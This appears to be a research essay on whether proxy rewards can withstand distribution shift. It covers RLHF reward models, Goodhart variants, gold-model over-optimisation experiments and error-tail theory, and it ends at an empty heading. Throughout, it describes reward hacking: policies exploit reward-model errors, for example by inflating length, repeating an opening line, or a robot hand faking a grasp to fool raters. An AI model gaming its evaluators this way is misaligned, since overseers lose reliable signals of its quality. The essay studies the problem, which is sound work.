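# Can a proxy reward be made invariant under distribution shift, so that over-optimisation is avoided?

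## Proxy rewards, distribution shift and the meanings of invariance

In reinforcement learning, a program tries things, a reward function scores each result, and the training procedure adjusts the program so that high scores become more common. A reward function is easy to write for a board game, but nobody knows how to write one for "summarise this article well", so developers train on a substitute called a proxy reward. The true reward is the function that would score every outcome as the developers would want. Over-optimisation sets in when training pushes the proxy up so far that the true reward starts to fall. The question is whether anyone can build a proxy that keeps matching the true reward whatever behaviour training produces.

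A system's policy, written π, is the rule by which it acts. A language model's policy gives each possible answer y to a prompt x a probability π(y|x). Tasks that run over many steps are usually modelled as a Markov decision process, which has a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function that gives the probability of each next state, and a discount factor that makes later rewards count for less. A policy's expected return J(π) is the discounted sum of rewards, averaged over the runs that the policy produces. In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) recommend treating the reward function in such a model as a proxy for the goal in most practical cases, because people can rarely specify the goal itself for complex tasks.

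### Fitting a reward model to comparisons

Developers of language models mostly learn their proxy reward from people's judgements, a method known as reinforcement learning from human feedback. They ask for comparisons rather than absolute scores because, as *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) reports, people in early experiments struggled to give consistent fine-grained scores. A neural network r(x, y), the reward model, then learns to turn these comparisons into scores.

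The usual bridge between choices and scores is the Bradley-Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952 and which also serves to rank sports teams from match results. If a labeller chose answer y_w over answer y_l, the model gives that choice the probability

$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_w)}}{e^{r(x,y_w)} + e^{r(x,y_l)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

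A gap of one point means a 73% chance that the labeller picks the higher-scoring answer, and a gap of three points means 95%. Fitting the network means choosing its parameters θ to minimise the average negative log-probability of the choices people made:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\big[\log \sigma\big(r_\theta(x,y_w) - r_\theta(x,y_l)\big)\big].$$

A pair that the network orders correctly by one point adds 0.31 to the loss. The same pair the wrong way round adds 1.31. (Ziegler and colleagues had labellers pick the best of four answers, which needs the same formula with four terms in the denominator.)

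Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, set out the assumptions under which the Bradley-Terry model correctly describes human choices. Every answer must have a fixed utility, each annotator must add a personal bias to it and pick the answer with the larger total, and the difference between the biases on two answers must follow a logistic distribution. Sun, Shen and Ton also note that preference data are sparse. A public leaderboard had more than 1.7 million comparisons of 130 language models, whereas a typical preference dataset compares each answer once. The network therefore cannot estimate each answer's score separately and has to predict scores from features of the text. Its scores for answers outside the dataset depend on which features it uses.

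The formula depends only on differences between scores. Adding the same constant to every answer's score changes no probability, so no number of comparisons can determine that constant. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, therefore recentred each of their reward models so that their starting policy scored zero on average.

With the reward model in hand, developers train the policy to score well on it, but with a charge for moving away from where it began:

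$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y\sim\pi(\cdot|x)}\big[r_\theta(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, \mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot|x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot|x)\big)\big].$$

Here π_ref is the reference policy, the model before this stage of training. The KL divergence is the average of log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) over answers drawn from π. It is zero when the two policies agree and grows as π moves away from π_ref. β sets the penalty per nat, the unit of KL divergence. Ziegler and colleagues gave several reasons for the penalty. It keeps the policy's answers varied, it keeps the policy within the range where the reward model is valid, and in their style-imitation tasks it kept the text coherent, since they had asked labellers to judge only style. The second has become the textbook reason, and *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that a policy trained on the learned reward alone may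 exploit the reward model's errors.

The best policy for this objective has a closed form,

$$\pi^*(y|x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)\, e^{r_\theta(x,y)/\beta},$$

so training reweights the reference policy, multiplying each answer's probability by a factor that grows exponentially with its score. The thesis *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024) reads this as Bayesian inference, with the reference policy as the prior and the reward as the evidence.

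### Why optimisation moves the data

Labellers compare answers drawn from the reference policy, but training then changes the policy, so the reward model has to score answers from a different distribution. Ziegler and colleagues noted that the reward model faces a large distribution shift once the new policy is very different from the old one, and they countered it by collecting new labels during training. The new labels helped on summarisation but made no clear difference on the simpler style tasks, so the damage from the shift evidently depends on the task.

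Training against a proxy raises the probability of answers that the proxy scores highly, including those it scores highly by mistake. Most other distribution shifts in machine learning don't favour a model's errors in this way. When a hospital buys a new scanner, for example, the images its diagnostic model receives change, but nobody chose the scanner to make the model err.

Suppose, for example, that a prompt has four possible answers, each with a quality and a length: A (2, 1), B (3, 2), C (4, 3) and D (1, 9). The true reward is quality and the proxy is length. The reference policy hardly ever produces D, so labellers only compare A, B and C. On those three answers, quality is exactly length plus one. The constant drops out of the Bradley-Terry formula, so both rewards give every comparison the same probability, and no number of further comparisons among the three could separate them.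 D, however, has the highest score of the four under length and the lowest under quality.

In this example, the reference policy gives A, B and C a probability of 33.3% each and D 0.1%. The table shows the optimal policy as β falls, calculated from the closed form above with length as the reward.

| β | KL divergence (nats) | Probability of D | Mean length (proxy) | Mean quality (true) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
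| reference policy | 0 | 0.1% | 2.01 | 3.00 |
| 4 | 0.03 | 0.6% | 2.20 | 3.15 |
| 2 | 0.15 | 3.0% | 2.52 | 3.25 |
| 1 | 2.54 | 44.6% | 5.44 | 2.43 |
| 0.5 | 6.88 | 99.8% | 8.99 | 1.01 |

Light optimisation helps because it moves probability from A towards C. With further optimisation, D becomes dominant and quality collapses, while the proxy reward keeps rising. This is a toy example, but Gao and colleagues measured the same rise and fall in real language models, using a fixed "gold" reward model as the true reward. D is within reach only because the reference policy gives it some probability. If that probability were exactly zero, no β could raise it. Language models, though, normally give every string of text some probability, however tiny.

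### Goodhart's law and its four variants

The general principle is called Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart, who observed in a 1975 paper on British monetary policy that statistical regularities tend to break down once someone uses them for control. The popular version is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways this can happen.

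In the regressional variant, the proxy is the goal plus noise, so selecting for a high proxy also selects for noise that happens to raise it. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, give the example of drafting basketball players on height alone, which produces a team that is worse than its height would suggest. In the extremal variant, selection pushes into a region where the old relation between proxy and goal no longer holds. For instance, a wind gauge may read too low once the wind exceeds its design limits, so the reading no longer tracks wind damage as it did. In the causal variant, the proxy is correlated with the goal, but intervening to raise the proxy does not raise the goal, as when someone carries an umbrella to make it rain. In the adversarial variant, another agent with its own goals games the proxy. In the standard example, which may be apocryphal, British authorities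 in colonial India paid a bounty on dead cobras, and local people bred cobras to collect it.

Answer D is a case of the extremal variant, the one closest to the subject here. Demski and Garrabrant think the four variants appear roughly in the order regressional, causal, extremal, adversarial as optimisation gets stronger. They add that extremal failures may give little or no warning, because weak optimisation never reaches the region where the proxy fails. *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”*, a forum reply to an earlier presentation of the four variants, objects that "adversarial" is too broad to be much use and that the regressional variant does not feel like what Goodhart was talking about. The second objection seems fair. When the goal and the noise are independent and normally distributed, the option with the highest proxy score is still the best bet, even though its true value tends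 to fall short of that score.

### Three shifts and four kinds of agreement

Researchers use "distribution shift" for several different changes, and a proxy can withstand one and fail under another.

In the four-answer example, optimisation shifts the mix of answers the policy produces. The prompts and the world stay the same.

A shift in the environment's dynamics changes where actions lead. For example, a delivery robot's reward model, fitted in a simulator, might score fast driving highly because driving fast always got the parcel to the door there. On a wet floor, the same action in the same spot could send the robot into a wall, even if its policy hasn't changed. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) prove in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* that, for many kinds of training data, such a change can leave the learned reward essentially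 unconstrained.

Distribution shift can also change the correlation between features and preference labels. *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning* (Ye, Zheng and Zhang, 2025) divides the features of an answer into those that reflect what people want and spurious ones, such as length or a flattering tone. In the training data, the chosen answers may be longer or more flattering, so a reward model can reduce its loss by rewarding those features. In the test data, the mix of wanted features is the same but the spurious features no longer correlate with the labels, and the reward model orders a much smaller share of pairs correctly.

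Different shifts can occur together, as when introducing D both changed the outputs and broke the correlation between length and quality. They still need different tests. A fixed set of test pairs can check whether a reward model holds up when one particular correlation breaks, but the pairs stay the same while training changes the policy's outputs.

"Invariant" can also mean several things. In the strongest sense, the proxy's values stay right, meaning that it gives each outcome the same score as the true reward, perhaps up to a constant. A weaker condition is that its outcome ranking stays right, so that it puts single outcomes in the correct order, whatever their scores. Its policy ranking stays right if J under the proxy orders all policies as J under the true reward does. The weakest condition is that its optimal policy stays right, so that whatever maximises the proxy also maximises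 the true reward. Length meets all four conditions over A, B and C, but none once D is included. A proxy that gives C one point and everything else zero meets the weakest condition across all four answers, even though it ties D with B.

Which kind of invariance a developer needs depends on how they will use the proxy. Sun and colleagues argue that a reward model only has to preserve the order of answers, since it is used to pick out good ones. That is right for best-of-n sampling, where one draws n answers and keeps the highest-scoring one. But a policy is a probability distribution over outcomes, and the order of single outcomes does not in general determine the order of distributions. The KL-penalised objective also depends on the scale of the reward. Doubling every reward changes no ranking, but it has the same effect as halving β, which lowers mean quality from 3.25 to 2.43 in the table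 above. Skalse and colleagues point out that practical training algorithms often fail to find the optimal policy, and that it may therefore be prudent to preserve the whole policy ranking.

Researchers use "invariance" to mean different things. Skalse and colleagues hold the environment fixed and ask which changes to a reward function leave something else, such as the optimal policy, unchanged. Ye and colleagues call a reward invariant if an answer's score stays the same when someone lengthens the answer or alters its tone. A function that scores every answer zero meets that condition but is useless, so a reward must also score answers correctly on the features that matter.

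A claim that a proxy is invariant is therefore vague unless it specifies which property is preserved and under which shifts. For example, a few thousand labelled pairs can test the claim that a reward model still orders pairs of outcomes correctly when length no longer correlates with quality. The claim that would rule out over-optimisation is much stronger, namely that the reward model still ranks policies correctly under any policy that training might reach.

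## What happens when a learned reward model is optimised hard

Checking whether a reward model ranks policies correctly requires scoring every policy with the true reward, and human judgements are too expensive to collect on that scale. Gao and colleagues replaced the humans with a large reward model, which they called the gold model, and defined its scores as the true reward. The gold model could label training data for smaller proxies and also score any answer that a policy later produced, so the researchers could see where a proxy's scores differed from the true reward.

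### The gold-model experiment

The gold model had 6 billion parameters, and the proxies had between 3 million and 3 billion. All the models, including the policies, came from OpenAI's GPT-3 family. The researchers first trained a starting policy, usually one with 1.2 billion parameters, to imitate human-written responses to a broad range of instructions. That policy generated pairs of answers, and the gold model labelled 100,000 pairs, always marking the answer it scored higher as preferred. Gao and colleagues trained the proxies on 90% of the pairs and kept the rest for testing.

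They optimised against each proxy in two ways. Best-of-n samples n answers from the policy and keeps the one the proxy scores highest, without changing the policy's weights. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, changes the policy in small steps. They left out the KL penalty in all but one of the reinforcement learning experiments.

Averaged over many prompts, the gold score rose and then fell under both methods, while the proxy score kept rising. The pattern is less regular for individual prompts. The table shows one example, the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", under best-of-n with a 12-million-parameter proxy.

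| n | Answer with the highest proxy score | Proxy score | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A ramble about mussels and clams | −0.19 | −0.52 |
| 3 | A pipe | 0.03 | −0.02 |
| 10 | A sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 30 | Something for stirring liquid | 0.65 | −0.15 |
| 100 to 1,000 | A tornado | 0.90 | −0.34 |
| 3,000 to 10,000 | A bore hole | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| 30,000 | A pothole | 0.95 | 0.55 |

The proxy score cannot fall as the sample grows. The gold score fluctuates, and only its average rises and then falls smoothly.

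### Two curves and their peaks

Gao and colleagues described the average gold score as a function of d, the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised policy and the starting policy. For best-of-n, nobody has to estimate that divergence. Suppose no two answers tie, and let u be the fraction of the reference policy's answers that score below a given answer. For one random answer, u is uniform between 0 and 1. For the best of n answers, u has density n·uⁿ⁻¹, and log u averages −1/n. So

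$$\mathrm{KL}_{\text{bon}} = \int_0^1 n u^{n-1}\log\!\big(n u^{n-1}\big)\,du = \log n + (n-1)\Big(-\frac{1}{n}\Big) = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}.$$

How far picking the best of several answers moves the policy depends on the number of answers, not on what the reward model's scores mean. Picking the best of 1,000 moves it 5.9 nats, and picking the best of 60,000 moves it 10.0 nats.

The curves that fitted the gold scores were

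$$R_{\text{bon}}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(a - b\log d),$$

where R is the gain over the starting policy. The coefficients a and b take different values in the two formulas and depend on the proxy. Gao and colleagues found these forms by trial, without deriving them from a theory, and they note that the second probably fails near d = 0, where its slope is infinite.

The first curve peaks where its derivative, a − 2bd, is zero. This happens at d = a/(2b), where the height is a²/(4b). The gain falls back to zero at d = a/b, which is four times the peak's KL divergence. The reinforcement learning curve peaks where a − b log d − b = 0, which gives d = exp(a/b − 1) and a height of b·exp(a/b − 1). Its gain falls back to zero at d = exp(a/b), which is about 7.4 times the peak's KL divergence.

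As an invented example, suppose a = 1 and b = 0.25 in the best-of-n formula. The gold score then peaks at 4 nats, which takes about 150 samples. Halving b doubles the height of the peak but moves it to 16 nats, which would take about 24 million samples. A developer who never draws more than a few thousand would see no fall in the gold score, even though it would still fall beyond the peak.

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula when they had data only up to n = 1,000, or about 6 nats. When they extended the experiment to n = 60,000, or about 10 nats, the formula accurately predicted the new gold scores. They found no simple formula that fitted the proxy scores well, although these scores grew roughly in proportion to d at high divergence.

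Gao and colleagues connect the coefficients a and b to two variants of Goodhart's law. The regressional variant, with independent and normally distributed noise, can explain why a is lower than the slope of the proxy score, but it can't make the gold score fall. They therefore expect b to come mostly from the extremal variant, which arises when the policy produces answers unlike the proxy's training data. This is their interpretation of the fits; they didn't measure the two effects separately. If it is right and b is zero, a proxy can exaggerate every policy's quality and still rank the policies along the training path correctly.

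### What moves the peak

Larger proxies did better. With the policy and the data held fixed, both best-of-n coefficients changed smoothly with the proxy's size, roughly in line with the logarithm of its parameter count. For reinforcement learning, one value of a fitted every size, while b fell as the proxy grew. Because the peak depends exponentially on a/b, even a modest reduction in b can make it occur much later in optimisation. Gao and colleagues interpret the smooth decline in b as a smooth improvement in robustness, but under their formulas a smaller b only delays the eventual fall in true reward.

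More data also raised the gold score and reduced over-optimisation once there were more than about 2,000 comparisons. Below that, proxies of every size did barely better than chance. One pass over 2,000 comparisons gave a validation loss of 0.686, against 0.693 for random guessing. Four passes over them gave 0.684, while one pass over 8,000 different comparisons gave 0.655, so the proxies needed new comparisons and not just more training steps. Above the threshold, a and b showed no clear trend as the amount of data increased.

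Gao and colleagues found that policy size had little effect on over-optimisation. They optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter policy and a 6-billion-parameter policy against the same small proxy. The larger policy started from a higher gold score and gained less, but both peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between proxy and gold score was about the same. They compared only two sizes, so the result may not generalise.

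Reinforcement learning needed far more KL divergence than best-of-n for the same gain. Best-of-n stays close to the starting policy, and its divergence grows like log n. In reinforcement learning, each step builds on the last, and without a penalty the divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of steps. A policy can also change in ways that add divergence without affecting either reward. The same KL divergence is therefore not equally safe under every method. The two methods looked more alike when gold score was plotted against proxy score instead of KL divergence, although reinforcement learning reached a higher peak gold score.

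In the remaining reinforcement learning experiment, Gao and colleagues varied the strength of the KL penalty and found that the gold score depended only on how far the policy had moved. A stronger penalty made training settle at a smaller divergence, much as early stopping would. At any given divergence, the penalised runs had higher proxy scores but no higher gold scores, so the penalty widened the gap between the two. The researchers warn that this result may be sensitive to training settings.

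### Over-optimisation without a separate reward model

Developers can also skip the reward model. One can rearrange the earlier formula for the optimal policy to give the reward:

$$r(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)} + c(x).$$

The term c(x) is the same for every answer to a prompt, so it drops out of any comparison. Putting the rest into the loss for preference data gives a loss on the policy itself:

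$$\mathbb{E}\big[g(z)\big], \qquad z = \beta\log\frac{\pi(y_w|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w|x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi(y_l|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l|x)}.$$

This is direct preference optimisation (DPO) when g(z) = −log σ(z). The related methods IPO and SLiC use (z − 1)² and max(0, 1 − z) respectively. All three train on a fixed set of comparisons and never use a reward model to score new answers, so they seem to avoid the usual cause of over-optimisation.

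In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using about 92,000 human comparisons. They tested each alignment method at seven values of β, which sets the strength of the KL constraint. GPT-4 then judged how often the models' summaries beat the human-written ones in the dataset. As the KL divergence grew, the win rate rose and then fell. Many runs with a weak KL constraint peaked a quarter of the way through a single pass over the data, then got worse.

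Gao's reinforcement learning curve, with win rate in place of gold score, fitted these results with half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence. A quadratic in d, the square root of the KL divergence, fitted about as well as Gao's curve, and it is essentially the best-of-n curve. The data therefore confirm that win rate rises and then falls as the KL divergence grows, but they don't establish which of the two formulas is better.

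The 1-billion-parameter models drifted furthest from the reference policy and began to over-optimise almost at once. At the other extreme, IPO at 6.9 billion parameters showed little or no fall. The shape of its loss offers an explanation. DPO's loss always gets smaller as z grows, so training keeps pushing the two answers' probabilities apart. IPO's loss is smallest at z = 1 and penalises any overshoot. (SLiC's goes flat beyond 1 without pulling z back, and SLiC behaved much like DPO.)

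Bad behaviour can arise even when no reward model ever scores a strange answer, because, as Rafailov and colleagues point out, the comparisons leave the policy badly underdetermined. Take a prompt with three possible answers, and suppose that one labeller prefers the first to the second while another prefers the second to the first. If the reference policy gives those two answers equal probability, DPO's loss is at its minimum whenever the new policy also gives them equal probability. The new policy could therefore minimise the loss by giving them 50% each, or by giving them 1% each and putting 98% on the third answer, which nobody ever judged. In a small artificial environment with a single comparison to learn from, all three methods moved substantial probability onto sequences outside the data.

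Length accounted for some of the over-optimisation. Rafailov and colleagues regressed each policy's implicit reward, β·log(π/π_ref), on the length of its answers. Length explained more of the variation in the smallest models and when the KL budget was tight. They suggest that a model with little capacity, or little room to depart from the reference policy, relies on the simplest feature available. But a version of DPO with a correction for length still over-optimised, and the correction may even have made the fall in performance worse. Making a reward insensitive to one known spurious feature evidently leaves others that the policy can exploit.

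### Judges that write out their verdicts

Newer reward models are often language models that read two answers and write down which is better. Some write out their reasoning first. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) tests whether that reasoning makes a reward model safer to optimise against. The tests used creative writing, where no program can check the answer.

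The experiment used pairs of Reddit stories, with readers' votes showing which story people preferred. A gold judge with 32 billion parameters was trained on 21,000 of these pairs, then relabelled about 21,800 more to train smaller judges of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. Half of the small judges learned by imitation to give only a verdict. The other half learned by reinforcement learning to reason first, with a reward for matching the gold judge's verdict. The judges were then used to train policies of 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. At each step, a policy wrote two new stories for each prompt, a judge picked one, and the policy was updated with DPO. Throughout the roughly 460 training steps, the gold judge rated the policies on the Elo scale, where a 100-point lead means winning about 64% of the time.

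The reasoning judges agreed with the gold judge more often than the verdict-only judges did, at every size, on the fixed set of human-written stories, but the policies trained with them usually did worse. The table gives the lead of the policy trained with the verdict-only judge over the one trained with the reasoning judge, with each policy taken at its best point.

| Policy size | Judge size | Lead of verdict-only judging (Elo) | 95% interval |
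|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 4B | −35 | −134 to 49 |
| 1.7B | 4B | 113 | 43 to 176 |
| 4B | 0.6B | 41 | −32 to 104 |
| 4B | 1.7B | 145 | 104 to 239 |
| 4B | 4B | 135 | 49 to 241 |
| 4B | 8B | 41 | −67 to 143 |
| 4B | 14B | 269 | 128 to 488 |
| 8B | 4B | 302 | 158 to 573 |

The intervals cover only the sampling of matches between stories. Each row compares one training run with one other, and a repeat might have come out differently. The two kinds of judge were also trained by different methods, so the experiment can't show that the reasoning itself caused the difference.

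One run shows familiar over-optimisation. A 4-billion-parameter policy trained with a reasoning judge of the same size reached its best gold rating, 803, at step 320. By step 460, its rating from its own judge had risen from 1,808 to 1,972, but its gold rating had fallen to 501. With a gap of about 300 points, the later policy would lose to the earlier one about 85% of the time. The ratings fluctuate, however, and the policy's gold rating at step 450 was 577.

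In other experiments, the fall was small or absent. Policies trained by verdict-only judges lost an average of 60 points between their peak and the end of training, compared with 130 for those trained by reasoning judges. The best verdict-only runs peaked at steps 430 and 450, which left hardly any time for a decline. When Raychev and colleagues loosened DPO's constraint by lowering β from 0.1 to 0.002, the peak gold rating rose from 357 to 1,122, and the proxy's rating rose with it. These results are consistent with Gao's curves, which predict a late peak for a good proxy, because a run that stops before the peak can't show whether there is one.

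The results on policy size are harder to reconcile with Gao's. Under reasoning judges, the two smallest policies peaked near the end of training, while the 4-billion-parameter policy peaked around step 320 and the 8-billion-parameter policy around step 130. Larger policies may learn to exploit a judge's weaknesses sooner. Gao and colleagues saw almost no effect of policy size, but they measured the peak's position in KL divergence rather than training steps, and used different models and a different task.

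*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) replicates Gao's setup more closely. They used a 70-billion-parameter gold model, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons. They tested best-of-n with up to 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts, which reaches about 8 nats. They analysed the height of the peak, which kept rising with more data, but only about as fast as the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. The trend held when they added enough noise to reverse a third of the labels. It also held from 600 comparisons upwards with no sign of Gao's threshold at 2,000, possibly because their proxies started from much better language models. However, larger proxies in Gao's experiments needed nearly as many comparisons as small ones to cross the threshold, though Gao and colleagues thought this might be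 peculiar to their setup.

Another recent approach gives a judge a rubric, a list of criteria on which to grade each answer. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) puts rubric grading in the same class as learned reward models, as something a policy can learn to exploit by complying selectively or hiding its errors. It argues that any evaluator compresses many qualities into a few numbers, so very different answers can get the same score. For example, a sound proof and a fabricated one might both earn full marks. The argument applies to rubrics, since two answers that satisfy the same listed criteria get the same grade whatever else is wrong with them. The argument doesn't show how quickly optimisation would find such answers, which takes measurements like Gao's.

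### Accuracy as a forecast

Developers usually choose between reward models by how often each one scores the better answer higher in a fixed set of answer pairs. If that accuracy predicted the result of optimisation, they could tell how robust a proxy is without training a policy.

Gao and colleagues hypothesised that two proxies with the same validation loss would be equally robust to optimisation, whether they reached that loss through a larger network or more data, and found weak evidence for this. Less encouragingly, Rafailov and colleagues found that for DPO and SLiC, the accuracy of a policy's implicit reward had little or no relation to its win rate. For IPO, an apparent weak relation arose entirely because larger models did better on both measures, and it disappeared among models of the same size.

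Raychev and colleagues ran the most direct test of whether a judge's accuracy predicts the quality of the policy it trains. They saved a reasoning judge at several stages of training and used each version to train a policy. The version saved after 250 steps agreed with the gold judge on 79.2% of the fixed pairs, and the version saved after 300 steps agreed on 82.3%, but the 250-step version trained the better policy. The researchers credit earlier work by Wen, Frick, Kim and their respective colleagues with establishing that accuracy can be a poor predictor of policy quality, and they extend the evidence to judges that write out their verdicts.

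However, a gap of about twenty points in judge accuracy was reflected in the policies' peak performance, although a gap of three points was not. Before any training on stories, the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge scored about 60%, and the policy it trained peaked at 542 Elo. The fully trained judge scored about 83%, and its policy peaked at 803. For verdict-only judges, the corresponding peaks were 476 and 961.

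One reason is that accuracy counts all mistakes equally. Raychev and colleagues show that in DPO, reversing the label on a pair changes the policy's update by an amount that depends on that pair. Two judges with equal error rates can therefore push a policy in different directions. A second reason is that the test pairs stay fixed while the policy changes. In the earlier four-answer example, length has perfect accuracy until D appears.

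### A gold model is not a person

All of these experiments judge the proxy by another model, which has errors of its own. Its gold score is G = T + s, where T is what people want and s is the gold model's error. A proxy trained on gold labels learns roughly G + e, or T + s + e, where e is the proxy's error in predicting G. Optimising the proxy selects for all three terms. The damage from e is detectable because the gold score excludes e, but any increase in s raises the gold score and so looks like a real improvement. If s grows under optimisation, T could stop rising well before the gold score does.

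In Gao's riddle, the gold model scored the pothole at 0.55 and the expected answer, a sponge, at 0.48. In Raychev's study, the gold judge's verdicts differed from readers' votes on 21% of held-out pairs of ordinary human-written stories, before any optimisation. After optimisation, in one pairing of policy and judge, 94% of the stories from the best verdict-only policy opened with the same line, yet the gold judge rated them highly. The judge compares two stories at a time, so it cannot detect repetition across a policy's stories that anyone who read ten of them would notice.

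Shared errors could also favour one proxy over another. Raychev's gold judge and small judges all came from the same family of models. The gold judge gave verdicts without reasoning, as did the small judges that came out ahead, so part of their lead might come from resembling it. To check, the researchers used a different and much larger judge, also from that family, to compare the best policies from each kind of small judge. The verdict-only policies won 42 of 80 comparisons, which is too close to even to settle the question. Aouad and colleagues used a gold model from a different family from their proxies. This makes shared errors less likely but doesn't rule them out, since models from different developers learn from much the same text.

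These objections cast more doubt on the size and position of the peak than on its existence. People rather than GPT-4 labelled the comparisons that Rafailov's models learned from, and GPT-4's evaluations still showed the same rise and fall. Rafailov and colleagues also cite a study with human users by Dubois and colleagues. Gao and colleagues mention that in other experiments with the same kind of prompts, their optimised policies wrote very long answers even when a short one would have been better.

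Human raters would not settle everything either, because they can be fooled. Gao and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which a robotic hand trained on human feedback learned to look as if it was grasping a ball when it wasn't. The raters approved, so a study that treated their approval as the true reward would have counted this as a success.

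## Why strong selection favours the proxy's errors

In the gold-model experiments, the true reward rose and then fell as optimisation continued. A simple model helps to show when that can happen. Write the proxy reward of an outcome as

$$U = V + X,$$

where V is the true reward and X is the proxy's error. All three vary from one outcome to the next, since the reference policy produces outcomes at random. An outcome can reach a very high U through a high V, a high X or some of both. Whether optimisation helps depends on how much of a very high U comes from V.

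### Normally distributed errors

Suppose V and X are independent and normally distributed with mean zero. Choose the constant k that makes V − kU uncorrelated with U:

$$\mathrm{Cov}(V-kU,\;U)=\mathrm{Var}(V)-k\,\big[\mathrm{Var}(V)+\mathrm{Var}(X)\big]=0.$$

For jointly normal variables, zero correlation implies independence. V − kU therefore averages zero at every value of U, which gives

$$\mathbb{E}[V\mid U=u]=\frac{\mathrm{Var}(V)}{\mathrm{Var}(V)+\mathrm{Var}(X)}\;u.$$

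Statisticians call this shrinkage, because the best estimate of V is the proxy score pulled towards the mean. If V has a standard deviation of 2 and X has a standard deviation of 1, the shrinkage factor is 4/(4 + 1) = 0.8. The best of 10 outcomes then has an average proxy score of 3.4 and an average true reward of 2.8. For the best of 1,000, the averages are 7.2 and 5.8, and for the best of a million, they are 10.9 and 8.7. The shortfall grows from 0.7 to 2.2, but the true reward keeps rising, so independent normal errors can't explain the measured fall in true reward.

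### How the tail of the error changes the result

If two outcomes have the same proxy score but one is truly better by one point, the better one has an error one point smaller. Its advantage therefore depends on how much more likely the smaller error is. If errors are normal with a standard deviation of 1, an error of 4 is about 90 times as likely as an error of 5, and an error of 9 is about 13,000 times as likely as an error of 10. If errors are exponential with mean 1, the ratio is 2.7 at every size. If errors follow a power law with density falling as x⁻⁴, an error of 4 is 2.4 times as likely as an error of 5, but an error of 99 is only 1.04 times as likely as an error of 100. Under the power law, good outcomes therefore have almost no advantage over bad ones at very high proxy scores.

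The table shows what happens when V is spread evenly between 0 and 1. The error has a standard deviation of 0.087 in all three columns, so the proxy's overall correlation with V is 0.96 in each. The power-law error has density proportional to x⁻⁴ above a minimum of 0.1.

| Share of outcomes kept, by proxy score | Mean true reward, normal error | Mean true reward, exponential error | Mean true reward, power-law error |
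|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 55% | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| 15% | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| 5% | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.92 |
| 0.18% | 0.97 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| 0.04% | 0.97 | 0.91 | 0.67 |
| 0.001% | 0.98 | 0.91 | 0.56 |

The three proxies give practically the same results when selection keeps the top 15% or more. With stricter selection, one keeps improving, one stops improving, and one loses nearly all the earlier gains from selection.

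El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, prove results of this kind for several pairs of distributions. They keep the top fraction α of outcomes by proxy score and examine how the correlation between U and V within that fraction changes as α shrinks. They call the Goodhart effect weak if the correlation tends to zero, which makes further optimisation useless, and strong if it turns negative, which makes further optimisation harmful. The exponential column shows a weak effect and the power-law column a strong one. With normal errors the correlation also tends to zero, but extremely slowly, and V keeps rising.

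The negative correlation arises because the higher the threshold a power-law error has to exceed, the further above it the error lies on average. If errors have a density proportional to x⁻⁴, those above 10 average 15 and those above 9 average 13.5. Among outcomes with a proxy score above 10, those with V = 0 must have an error above 10, so their scores average 15. The better outcomes, with V = 1, only need an error above 9, so their scores average 13.5 + 1 = 14.5, which is lower.

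The effect of strong selection depends on how heavy the error's tail is relative to the true reward's. If both follow power laws and the true reward has the heavier tail, El-Mhamdi and Hoang show that the proxy becomes an excellent guide to the true reward among the highest-scoring outcomes. For heavy-tailed errors, they suggest a rough limit on selection, which is to keep at least a share √(1/ρ² − 1) of outcomes, where ρ is the correlation before selection. A correlation of 0.99 would justify keeping the top 14%, and keeping only the top 1% would require a correlation of 0.99995. The limit gives 30% for the table above, but the true reward there peaks when about 8% of outcomes are kept. In one of their own examples, harm starts only when about one outcome in four million is kept.

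They also simulated a recommender system whose users came to prefer whatever they had already seen, an effect that the proxy underestimated. They sampled 100,000 versions of the algorithm, which differed only in a step size. The proxy and true scores had a correlation of 0.8, but the version with the highest proxy score had a true score of 986, compared with 56,539 for the best version.

### Errors that depend on the true reward

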